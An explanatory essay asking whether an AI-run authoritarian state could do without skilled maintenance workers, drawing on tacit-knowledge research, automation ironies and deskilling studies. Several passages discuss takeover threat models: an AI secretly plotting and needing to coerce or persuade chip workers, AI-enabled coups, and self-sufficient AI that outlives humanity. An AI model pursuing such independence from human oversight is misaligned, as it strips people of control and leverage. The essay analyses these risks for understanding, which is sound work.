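# Maintenance, repair and tacit knowledge: can automated states run without skilled workers?

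## The claim that automated states will still need skilled workers

An automated state is one in which AI systems and machines do most of the work of production, administration and security. None exists yet. Researchers who study AI and dictatorship take the idea seriously because every ruler so far has needed other people, from soldiers and tax officials to the engineers who run the power stations, and a ruler who no longer needed them would have much less reason to care what they want. Skeptics reply that power plants, data centers, chip factories and automated security systems break down, and that only skilled workers can keep them running. On this view, a dictator who replaced the army and the civil service with AI would still need the cooperation of workers such as electricians.

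### Why it matters whether rulers need workers

The American political scientist Gene Sharp, who studied nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from the society they govern. He listed six sources of power: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and the means to punish. All six depend to some degree on cooperation, so people can cut them off. Workers can stop work and paralyze the economy, and soldiers can mutiny. Sharp also held that the more closely rulers want to control a society, the more help they need. Automation could weaken that relation, because software could do much of the watching and paperwork that used to take many helpers.

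Sharp argued that a ruler's need for people's cooperation is not enough to restrain the ruler. Refusal has to spread widely and survive repression, and it usually takes occupational groups, religious bodies or other independent organizations to sustain it. In his account, whether such groups can restrain a ruler depends partly on how badly the ruler needs what they supply. Automation would change how much the ruler needs from them.

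*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, applies similar reasoning to the history of the state. Governments invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. The paper gives the rentier state as an example of a government that needs its citizens less. Such a state lives on oil revenue or other outside income, taxes its citizens little, and can afford to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made the point about individuals in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She said that a state can lock people up but cannot take their labor from them and keep it.

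Workers' position in the system counts as well as their number. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell, in *Carbon democracy*, traced how control over flows of energy could open or close democratic possibilities. As Columbia News summarized his thesis, dependence on coal helped to create modern democracy, because the industry needed so many workers and because they could shut down the entire system with a general strike. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* offers a rough formula for this kind of power:

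Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in politics if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to coordinate. In France, services make up about 80 percent of the economy, yet strikes in the other 20 percent can bring the country to a halt, so office workers benefit from a threat that only truck drivers and dockers can carry out. If that is right, a small body of maintenance workers could preserve everyone's leverage in an automated state. The essay expresses unease about this step because it is hard to falsify. Democracies would look stable until the last vital worker became unnecessary. The argument also assumes that the technicians would use their position to help others, not just to get better pay.

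### The argument in premises

Keeping a machine in service involves operation, maintenance and repair. For an elevator in an apartment building, operation means bringing the car to the right floor and opening the doors. Maintenance means routinely lubricating the rails, checking the brake and replacing worn cables before they fail. Repair means finding out why the car has stopped between floors, getting at the broken part and fixing it. Electronic controllers have replaced the attendants who once operated elevators by hand, but mechanics still do the maintenance and repair.

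The skeptical argument is mainly about maintenance and repair. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An automated state runs on physical systems: power plants and grids, data centers, chip factories, supply chains, drones and cameras.
2. These systems wear out and break down, sometimes in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. Maintaining and repairing them takes skill and hands that machines lack.
4. So the rulers of an automated state go on depending on people.
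5. Those people can refuse to work, and rulers cannot easily replace or coerce them.
6. So rulers must still take some account of what those people want.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expects AI to stop needing people fairly soon. Yet *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) compares AI systems to a living body, because just to stay powered on they would have to counteract entropy continuously by maintaining, repairing and eventually replacing the equipment they run on.

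The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and part of the case for that premise is about manual dexterity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debated whether robots could take over this work. Lee argued that today's humanoid robots are too fragile and handle objects far less well than people do. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor does not relieve anyone of repair work. Lee also thinks that the last part of a job will take the longest to automate. A machine may do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1 percent, and the same goes for climbing telephone poles or threading cable through crawl spaces.

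The rest of the case concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. According to an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, engineers hold much of the expertise behind advanced chips in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and rival organizations have struggled to copy it. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the factories. The economist David Autor uses the term Polanyi's paradox for the underlying difficulty, which is that tasks people can perform but cannot explain are hard to program.

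Cotra answered that companies will train AI on the know-how of chip workers because automating their jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. She also suspects that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing machines far more useful. AI Impacts also raised the possibility of learning by trial and error, but noted that relying on an untested ability to run a supply chain would be a gamble, and that a system that practiced beforehand would be easy to notice. That objection works against an AI plotting in secret but has much less force against a government, which can train its repair robots in the open.

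Premise 5 is a claim about politics, and it can fail even if every machine needs a human mechanic. A ruler can pay the mechanics lavishly, put them under guard, or bring in others from abroad. AI Impacts considered whether an AI could enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, and judged this much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the chip supply chain alone spans the world. A dictator faces an easier task at home but lacks the same control over the foreign engineers who make the spare parts. Automation may also make the remaining workers harder to replace. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that it leaves people the hardest tasks while eroding the skills those tasks need.

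### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Lee and AI Impacts were both writing about a takeover by AI systems, not by a dictator. Lee observed in an earlier article, quoted in a reader's comment at his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. He concluded in reply to other readers that people should avoid putting AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure. On the labor left, Jacobin's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* describes AI as still wholly dependent on human labor and emphasizes the workers who train and enable it.

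A closely related argument about dictators concerns police and soldiers rather than maintenance workers. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) distinguishes surveillance from enforcement and points out that the people who carry out a regime's coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. Replacing these enforcers with robots would weaken Lian's argument but strengthen the one about maintenance, since the robots would need upkeep.

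Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) rejects the claim most directly. It grants that even dictators rely on others today for military force, administration and economic output, but argues that a new ruler could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by replacing the strikers with AI workers, and could later replace loyal supporters too. The analysis assumes AI that can control robots good enough to fully replace soldiers and manual laborers, so it starts at a point where premise 3 is already false. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to expect that point to arrive: robots will proliferate once AI can do the cognitive work that people do. Lee declined to defend a strong claim that machines will never manage without people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and both sides could be right about different decades.

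### Four questions inside "dependence"

Even when a ruler needs workers, how much they can demand depends on how many there are, how hard they are to replace, how quickly things fail without them, and whether the ruler will keep needing them.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of production and count them. She thinks the order of magnitude matters because once the figure falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing collaborators could be enough to keep the systems running. The number also matters for a dictator, who could select and watch a thousand technicians far more closely than a million, although a small workforce can organize more easily.

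Skill can matter less even while many workers are still needed. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a stage in which people still do the physical work but AI directs them, using phones or other sensors to follow each worker's actions and give advice in real time. They suggest that this could make workers more interchangeable. A ruler would then need many workers but no particular ones, and a walkout by one crew would achieve little if the next crew could follow the same instructions. One of Lee's readers noted that something similar already happens in Amazon's warehouses, where workers take items off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction.

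Skilled workers' bargaining power also depends on how quickly systems fail without them. An electricity grid can go down in minutes, but AI Impacts puts the working life of data center processors at about five to seven years, so a ruler cut off from new chips might have years to find another supplier. Slow decay gives a government time to train replacements or arrest the organizers, which leaves workers with little leverage in immediate negotiations.

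Davidson and Hadshar treat dependence on human manual labor as temporary, ending when robots outdo the best manual workers at every task. Lee expects it to last longer. Because specialized machines are cheaper and sturdier than humanoid ones, he thinks firms will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the arrangement. Production could then grow enormously but always need some people.

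### Self-sufficient AI as a measure

Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI offers a common standard for these questions. It covers a set of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The machines would have to expand this industry as well as maintain it. They would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power sources for them.

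If AI reached that milestone, premise 3 would be false everywhere. A dictator could escape dependence well before then, since a state does not have to grow forever and can buy chips and spare parts from abroad. Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more relevant for policy. In her conversation with Lee, she described an AI population that a thousand people could sustain by doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. She then suggested a version with millions of robots and a few thousand people to handle the remaining tasks. Lee agreed that AI could direct willing people a decade or more before robots could cost-effectively do everything people do. But he rejected the headcount, saying that the tasks are too varied and scattered and might require anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions of people.

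Rulers could depend less on people by needing fewer workers or by needing less skilled ones. Evidence that a novice with an earpiece can repair a pump bears on how much skill the work requires, but it doesn't show that the pump can be kept running without anyone.

Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as capability. Developers might build AI that could run every power plant by operating robots, while people still built and maintained the plants. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. This gap between capability and deployment also protects workers from a dictator, but only until somebody closes it, and Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to hurry to do so. She also expects a confusing period in which people do odd tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Governments could try to keep the gap open. Another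 of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of tacit knowledge explain why a skill may be hard to transfer to a machine, but they don't estimate how many workers are needed. A controlled experiment can test premise 3 for a particular repair by measuring whether a robot, or an untrained person with AI instructions, completes it under known conditions. It provides much less evidence about an unusual fault that appears in a plant's tenth year of operation.

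Official staff counts for plants, mines and vehicle fleets that already run with few people can understate how many workers they need. A site with nobody on it may still rely on a distant control room, visiting contractors and the manufacturer's engineers. Cases in which skilled workers left or went on strike come closest to the situation skeptics have in mind, because they show how soon service suffers. But some workers usually stay, and managers or newcomers fill in for the others, so a system may keep running because of the replacements rather than its machines.

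Only forecasts directly estimate how long automated states will need skilled workers, and they depend heavily on judgment. In a discussion of the same humanoid robots, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave a median of fifty years.

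## Know-how that cannot be written down

Premise 3 of the skeptical argument, that maintenance and repair take skill that machines lack, owes much to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." For instance, people can recognize a familiar face without being able to say which features they go by. Skeptics add that if nobody can put a skill into words, nobody can program a machine to have it.

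### From Polanyi to Autor

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that someone who can ride a bicycle usually cannot explain how they keep their balance. He distinguished focal awareness, which is awareness of what a person is attending to, from subsidiary awareness, which is awareness of the clues they rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on small sensations of tilt and pressure. People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or even ignorant of the clues. Polanyi thought that examining the clues directly does not help much, because a detail loses its meaning when it gets a person's whole attention. In *The Rise of the Machine*, the philosopher Charles Lowney (2026) illustrates this with an artist's portrait of the journalist Ida B. Wells, composed from many small photographs. Viewers who examine the photographs one at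 a time stop seeing Wells.

This argument is about the limits of what people can describe. People can still pass on a skill without describing it, as they do when they train apprentices.

In 2014 David Autor used Polanyi's paradox to explain which jobs had been hard to computerize. Bookkeeping, data entry and repetitive assembly work follow rules that a programmer can spell out, and computers reduced the demand for people to do them. Professional work that requires judgment was harder to computerize, as was manual and service work that requires people to see and move flexibly. Maintenance involves both kinds of work, since a mechanic has to work out what is wrong and then fix it by hand.

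In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the MIT economist Michael Piore calls Autor's conclusions premature, though not necessarily wrong. He draws on years of visits to factories that were installing new equipment. The engineers who had designed a machine, or the vendor's staff, would get it running and then hand it over to operators and maintenance workers with less schooling. Those workers came to understand the machine differently from the engineers, often modified it, and had great trouble explaining what they were doing. Such learning can continue for years. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, productivity rose by about 2 percent a year for fifteen years without new capital investment. If Piore is right, a repair robot that had only the designers' drawings would lack much of what the maintenance crew knows. He leaves open whether anyone could codify that knowledge.

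### The laser that nobody could build from instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which written instructions were not enough. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970, produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide gas. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories, interviewing scientists there and at five laboratories in North America. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or brought in someone who had worked at one. One British group built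 what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one reason a laser built from a circuit diagram could fail. The builder would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The wire's inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) then stopped the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

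Scientists could also go wrong by taking the instructions too seriously. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found this impossibly difficult. But a third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

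Collins did not conclude that written instructions could never be enough. The early articles served mainly to establish who had built the laser first, and competing scientists withheld information. One said that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Reinvention was also possible. A British defense laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians. The developers of that version had worked largely by trial and error, and one of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

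Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Lowney summarizes. Relational tacit knowledge, such as the position of the capacitor, is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as cycling. Collins thinks science could in principle explain these skills too, and that a machine able to perform them would show this. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part in social life. Taber, reviewing the 2010 book in which Collins set out the scheme, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge. In Collins's view, only the collective kind has so far proved impossible to make explicit.

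Relational knowledge gives workers the least protection, since others can capture it by writing a better report or asking a good question. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) examined Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat them. He suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could make findings easier to reproduce.

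Collective tacit knowledge seemed harder to automate. Collins argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because doing so takes social understanding that no algorithm captures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had also ruled out computer drivers, because he thought nobody could spell out the bodily skill of driving as instructions. Driverless cars now navigate city traffic. Lowney still thinks both men identified skills that nobody can reduce to rules. If so, their mistake was to conclude that machines therefore couldn't drive.

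### Why a learning machine needs no stated rule

The same inference appears in Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, according to which someone must extract tacit knowledge and express it in words before AI can learn or use it. That is true of a conventional program. Machine learning works differently. Call a situation *x* and a skilled person's response to it *y*. A conventional programmer has to write down the rule that leads from *x* to *y*. To train a learning system, engineers instead do the following:

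1. They collect many recorded pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), such as photographs of faces and the names that someone who knows the people has given them.
2. They set up a flexible function f_θ, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, θ.
3. They measure the function's average error, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is a penalty for each wrong or inaccurate response.
4. They have a computer change θ slightly in whatever direction reduces the error, and repeat this many times.
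5. They test the result on examples that the system has not seen.

The person who labels the photographs has to recognize the faces but never has to explain how. The engineers can't easily extract a rule from the finished system either, because what it has learned is spread across its parameters. Lowney sees a close parallel with Polanyi's clues, which also combine into a result that nobody can fully trace back. The machine has acquired the skill even though neither the labeler nor the builders can explain it. Collins would say that the machine's success shows the skill was explicable all along, but Lowney disagrees. A ruler has little reason to care who is right as long as the machine does the work.

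Engineers can also label the examples by outcome, which lets a system favor the habits of people who get good results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a system at a large American software company. Their data covered 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it looking for the underlying problem. The system used GPT-3, an early large language model. Its developer trained it further on past chats labeled with outcomes, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, for example, and the system could learn that habit without anyone stating it as a rule. It suggested replies that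 agents could send, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 0.30, or about 15 percent, from a base of 1.97. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and that agents kept some of their gains during outages of the assistant. Managers chose who got access first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

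*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, with less encouraging results on whether problems stayed solved. It covered 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience, about half of whom received an assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Over four weeks in early 2024, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 percent and slightly raised customer ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. Agents who had the highest ratings beforehand saw their ratings fall and repeat contacts rise, possibly because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. In maintenance, the equivalent of a repeat contact is a second breakdown, and a quick diagnosis is of little use if the machine soon fails again.

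People stayed in charge in both studies, so neither shows that AI could do the job alone. The first does show that a machine can pass on experienced workers' habits to novices without anyone writing those habits down. This makes experienced workers easier to replace even where an employer still needs the same number of people.

### Unrecorded and unrecordable skill

Customer support is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The agents worked through a chat window, so the software recorded most of what they saw and did, and the researchers had about 3 million chats to study. Skeptics can accept the results and still reply that repair crews leave no comparable record. A work order may say "replaced bearing" and omit the twenty minutes it took to work out that the bearing was at fault. Even the call-center assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. *Minds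 and machines*, Pedota's 2026 study of how AI changes the way firms learn, uses the term "data heritage" for the accumulated data that a firm's AI can learn from. A plant with thirty years of poor records can start keeping better ones, but it cannot recover the details of repairs it failed to document.

How much this protects workers depends on why the records are missing. A skill may be unrecorded, meaning that someone could capture what a learner would need but nobody has, or unrecordable, meaning that no practical record would be enough. Polanyi's observation does not show which is true, because a person may be unable to describe a skill that a microphone or camera can capture.

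Consider a mechanic who hears that a bearing in a water pump is failing. The bearing lets the pump's shaft turn smoothly on a set of steel balls held between two rings. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe how learners come to recognize such signs through repeated exposure, giving as examples the sound of an overworked engine and the smell of oil beginning to burn. Engineers have already put part of this particular skill into a formula. If the outer ring has a damaged spot, each ball makes a click as it rolls over it, at a frequency of

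f = (N/2) × s × (1 − (d/D) cos α)

where N is the number of balls, s the number of turns the shaft makes per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle along which the balls' centers travel, and α the angle at which the balls press on the rings. With nine balls, 30 turns per second, d/D = 0.2 and α = 0, the damaged spot produces 108 clicks per second. A vibration sensor can detect that.

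Real pumps also make other noises. The mechanic can tell a bad bearing from a misaligned shaft by ear, perhaps without being able to say how. The plant can still record the sound, the mechanic's verdict and what the crew found when they took the pump apart. With enough such cases, a system could learn the distinction without anyone having to put it into words.

The mechanic may also know that this pump has rattled harmlessly ever since a contractor replaced its base. A good logbook would preserve this relational knowledge, but the mechanic might prefer to leave it out. Collins found laser scientists who answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed what they did not know to ask about. Maintenance workers who understood that such details gave them bargaining power could do the same. A government would then learn more from sensors and cameras than from asking questions.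 The call-center agents could not withhold their knowledge in a comparable way, because their employer already had their chats.

Touch is harder to capture because what a hand feels depends on how it pushes. If a mechanic turns a shaft by hand to feel for roughness, a useful record has to include both the movement and the sensation. Robot developers are trying to collect data of this kind.

Rare faults may leave almost nothing to record. If a certain fault occurs once in twenty years per pump, a plant with one pump may wait decades to see it, while a manufacturer that collects data from 10,000 identical pumps would see about 500 cases a year. Pooling does not help with a one-of-a-kind machine, but a mechanic would have no earlier examples either. Both the mechanic and an AI system would have to reason from what they know about other machines and try things out. The inventors of the TEA laser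 worked this way, although mistakes on a laboratory bench do much less harm than mistakes at a waterworks that supplies a city.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to stop the pump now or keep it running until the weekend. The decision depends on what else is broken, how much risk the supervisor will accept, and whether "urgent" on a work order really means today. Knowing these things is collective knowledge, the kind that comes closest to being impossible to record, because the conventions keep changing and records go out of date. A new mechanic with excellent hearing would also lack this knowledge and would learn it by working there. In a heavily automated plant, software would set most of the schedule and priorities, so there would be fewer unwritten conventions to learn.

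## Why automation leaves people the hardest work

Even if machines can learn from recordings of skilled work, engineers will automate some tasks years before others. In the meantime, people do the remaining tasks, which can be harder than the job they had before. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on process plants and aircraft cockpits. The more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. She called such effects ironies because designers expect the opposite.

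### Four problems for the operator

Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them. They automate the tasks they know how to specify, and operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge pointed out that the remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and that designers may give little thought to helping anyone do them.

One task that automation leaves to people is watching the system in case it fails, which they do badly. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

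Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. A practiced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an unpracticed one overshoots and corrects back and forth. Months of monitoring can erode a practiced operator's skill, because people lose their sense of timing and find it harder to recall what they rarely use. They also lose touch with the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that.

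Bainbridge's last concern was the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s had often run them by hand, and she reported a worry that the new systems were "riding on their skills." Their successors would not have those skills. Classroom teaching could not replace the experience, since people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.

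### An upset at a chemical plant

A hypothetical reactor shows how these problems combine. It has to stay at 80°C. The reaction gives off heat, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The designers understood temperature control, so they automated it. When the reactor warms up, a controller opens the water valve further. The designers could not list every possible fault, so they left the unlisted ones to the operator.

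Over three weeks, mineral deposits build up in the jacket and the water removes heat less effectively. The controller compensates by opening the valve from 50 percent to 70 and then to 95. The temperature stays at 80°C, and the operator, who has watched a flat line for months, does not notice the valve opening. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is beyond control.

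At three in the morning the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. A dozen alarms go off within a minute, and the operator can't tell which came first. The operator switches to manual control and cuts the supply of raw material, but the temperature takes several minutes to respond. Someone with recent practice at manual control would wait, but this operator cuts the supply again and cools the reactor too far, then restores too much and sends the temperature back up. By now it is unclear whether the fault or the operator's corrections are causing the swings.

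A colleague who ran the reactor by hand for ten years might have remembered the deposits and checked the valve first, but a recruit hired after the automation has never had a reason to learn about them.

The plant could avoid much of this by shutting the reactor down automatically, which Bainbridge recommended wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Shutdown is not an option for an aircraft in flight. In 2009, faulty airspeed readings led the automatic flight system on Air France flight 447 to hand control to the crew, and the aircraft then stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed the absence of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

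### How well pilots fly without automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. In one test they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. In another test the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, and only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, though only two said they ever practiced with all the automation off.

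If these results are typical, people keep their manual skills longer than their ability to work out where they are and what has gone wrong. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), which fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring automated systems. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so their test cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost or whether automation was the reason.

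Hand skills held up less well in a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and also rely heavily on automation, and comparing the two groups cannot separate the effects of these factors. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew basic maneuvers on instruments without automation. Both studies measured pilots' skills at only one point in time.

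If a ruler dismisses skilled workers and calls them back in an emergency, some of their skills may have faded. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of the autopilot and flight computer appeared to fade more than knowledge of how an aircraft flies. The groups were small, so the result is only suggestive, and it concerns time away from work, not the effect of working alongside automation. Half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern into the computer, whether or not they had been away.

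### Doctors who had worked with AI

The most widely cited evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 began using AI software to highlight suspicious growths. The software was then on some days and off on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

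The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. Poland also suspended its screening program partway through the study. The centers then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, almost doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

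The study also does not show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a loss of motivation and focus seems more plausible than doctors forgetting in three months what they had learned over decades, and it would be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they gave it up, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors did better while they had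 AI and showed no significant change once it was gone. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so the effect there may have been temporary. The Norwegian evidence is also limited, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

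Researchers in Japan also found no decline in unaided performance across more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single center and that the research team included developers of the software.

These studies are weak evidence of lasting skill loss among doctors. But the doctors in them all kept steering the camera and examining the bowel themselves. Someone who spends ten years watching a machine do the whole job gets far less practice, and none of the studies tested how that affects skill.

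### From control rooms to AI agents

Several recent writers apply Bainbridge's argument to generative AI, which can do office and engineering work that earlier automation left to people. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen argues that experts who supervise AI agents lose the practice that made them good supervisors, and that newcomers never get that practice. He expects some firms to rely on "AI fixers," who keep doing the work themselves so that they can step in when an agent fails.

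A June 2026 essay from the consulting practice Great Circle describes how this might happen among the engineers who keep large computer systems running. These engineers learned from routine troubleshooting which services were fragile and what a healthy system looked like. When AI tools take over the routine work, their knowledge of the system goes out of date, and they are left with the strangest failures. The essay says that with AI, a process that took decades in aviation now takes months or weeks, but it offers no measurements.

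AI may affect younger workers most. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm junior ones, who benefit from working with experts. This seems to conflict with the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which novices gained the most and kept some of their gains when the AI assistant was down. Both could be true, since novices may learn common cases from an assistant but still be unprepared for rare ones.

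Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, urge caution about applying the classic findings on automation to generative AI. Researchers established those findings in trained operators doing well-defined tasks, while people with no training now use generative AI for almost anything, so it is an open question whether the effects carry over. A power plant that replaced its control software with AI would be much closer to the original setting, because its operators would still be trained and have a defined job.

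### What follows for a ruler

Bainbridge's argument supports the skeptics while automation is partial, because the workers who handle what machines cannot are hard to replace. But these workers may seldom be needed, which limits what a strike can achieve. Suppose a power plant has an emergency that operators must handle manually once every two years on average. A one-month strike there would have about a 4 percent chance of coinciding with an emergency, so the government could probably wait it out. If operators at 500 such plants went on strike together, about 21 emergencies would occur that month. The operators' bargaining power would therefore depend heavily on whether they could organize across plants.

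The argument loses its force if AI can also handle the abnormal cases. Software doesn't get bored or lose a skill through disuse, and engineers can copy it to every plant. Bainbridge herself wanted automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds, because no human could react in time. But she thought people would always have a substantial role, partly because some tasks would not be worth the cost of automating and partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without a human in charge. A dictator can more easily ignore public objections. A harder obstacle is that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge raised this as a problem for training operators, but it also applies to training AI.

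Progress toward full automation could make the ironies worse before they disappear. If a plant has 100 upsets a year and its operators deal with all of them, they get plenty of practice. If AI learns to deal with 99, the operators face one a year, probably the most difficult. The plant needs operators until AI can deal with that one too. Even then, someone would have to clean the deposits out of the reactor's jacket, because better control software can't do physical repairs.

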